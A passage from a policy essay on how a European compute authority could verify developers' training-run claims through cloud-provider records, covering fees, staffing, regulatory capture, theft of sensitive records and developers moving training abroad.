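Another advantage is that industry fees would fund the oversight. A compute authority could base its fees on revenue from renting AI chips, so a cloud provider that serves banks but has no large cluster would pay nothing. A regulator funded by a few large companies may become reluctant to annoy them, although the law sets the fee and a company cannot withhold it after an unfavourable finding. METR protects its independence by refusing money from the companies it evaluates, which avoids this conflict of interest but would be hard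 to extend to every large training run in Europe.

The joint teams would also be useful if they had different members. A team at Calder would need cloud examiners and people who have trained large models, and it might borrow the model trainers from the AI Office and national AI authorities.

### Objections to the model

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people an authority would need to check training runs. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Ten reviews of that size a year would take 275 person-weeks, or about six people working 45 weeks each. Even if uncooperative companies doubled the work, the team would be small by the standards of financial supervision. But six suitable people may still be harder to find than sixty bank examiners, because people who can check a training run are scarce and developers pay them well.

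An authority that cannot hire people who can interpret the evidence will depend on the companies to explain it. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a concern that large technology companies are already becoming "co-stewards" of the EU's AI rules because regulators rely on their infrastructure and expertise. If the authority used Calder's records to check Larkfield, it would rely less on Larkfield but more on Calder. Outside evidence, such as electricity meter readings, would limit its reliance on both.

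A deeper objection is that resilience overseers have the wrong habits for detecting lies. They and the provider usually both want the service to keep running, so they can send draft plans and hold friendly closing meetings, but Calder may want Larkfield's figure to stand. The objection has some merit, but it applies less to financial supervisors in general. They routinely compare what a bank reports with the records behind it, and DORA inspections serve partly to check a provider's reports. The new authority would need to learn from supervisors who look for misreporting as well as from those who test backups.

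The risk of theft is harder to address. Anthropic counts information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and METR's redactions suggest that even general findings can help a competitor. An authority that held the training records of every large developer in Europe would be an obvious target for spies. Losing those records would also be embarrassing, since the AI Office asked developers in its first requests how they prevent the theft of their models, according to Unless. As with banks' security data, inspectors could read the most sensitive records on Calder's own systems and keep only totals and hashes. This would leave them with weaker evidence, but that seems acceptable in most cases because a dispute about chip time rarely requires anyone to copy the model.

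Developers could also avoid the cloud. If renting from Calder means that officials may examine the logs, a large developer has one more reason to build its own data centre. A law that applied to anyone operating a large cluster, whether or not they rent the chips to others, would remove that incentive. But when a developer uses its own data centre, inspectors would still lose the cloud provider's separate records, and would probably have to visit more often.

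Moving training abroad would only partly free a developer from the duties if they applied to every large model on the EU market. Larkfield could train in Texas, but it would still need records that the authority accepted before it could sell the model in Paris. Some developers might keep their best models out of Europe to avoid these duties, which would deprive European customers of those models and leave the authority with no figure to check. If a developer trained in its own data centre abroad and never sold the model in the EU, a law of this kind could not cover the developer. Only the government of the country where the chips are located could compel it to open its records.
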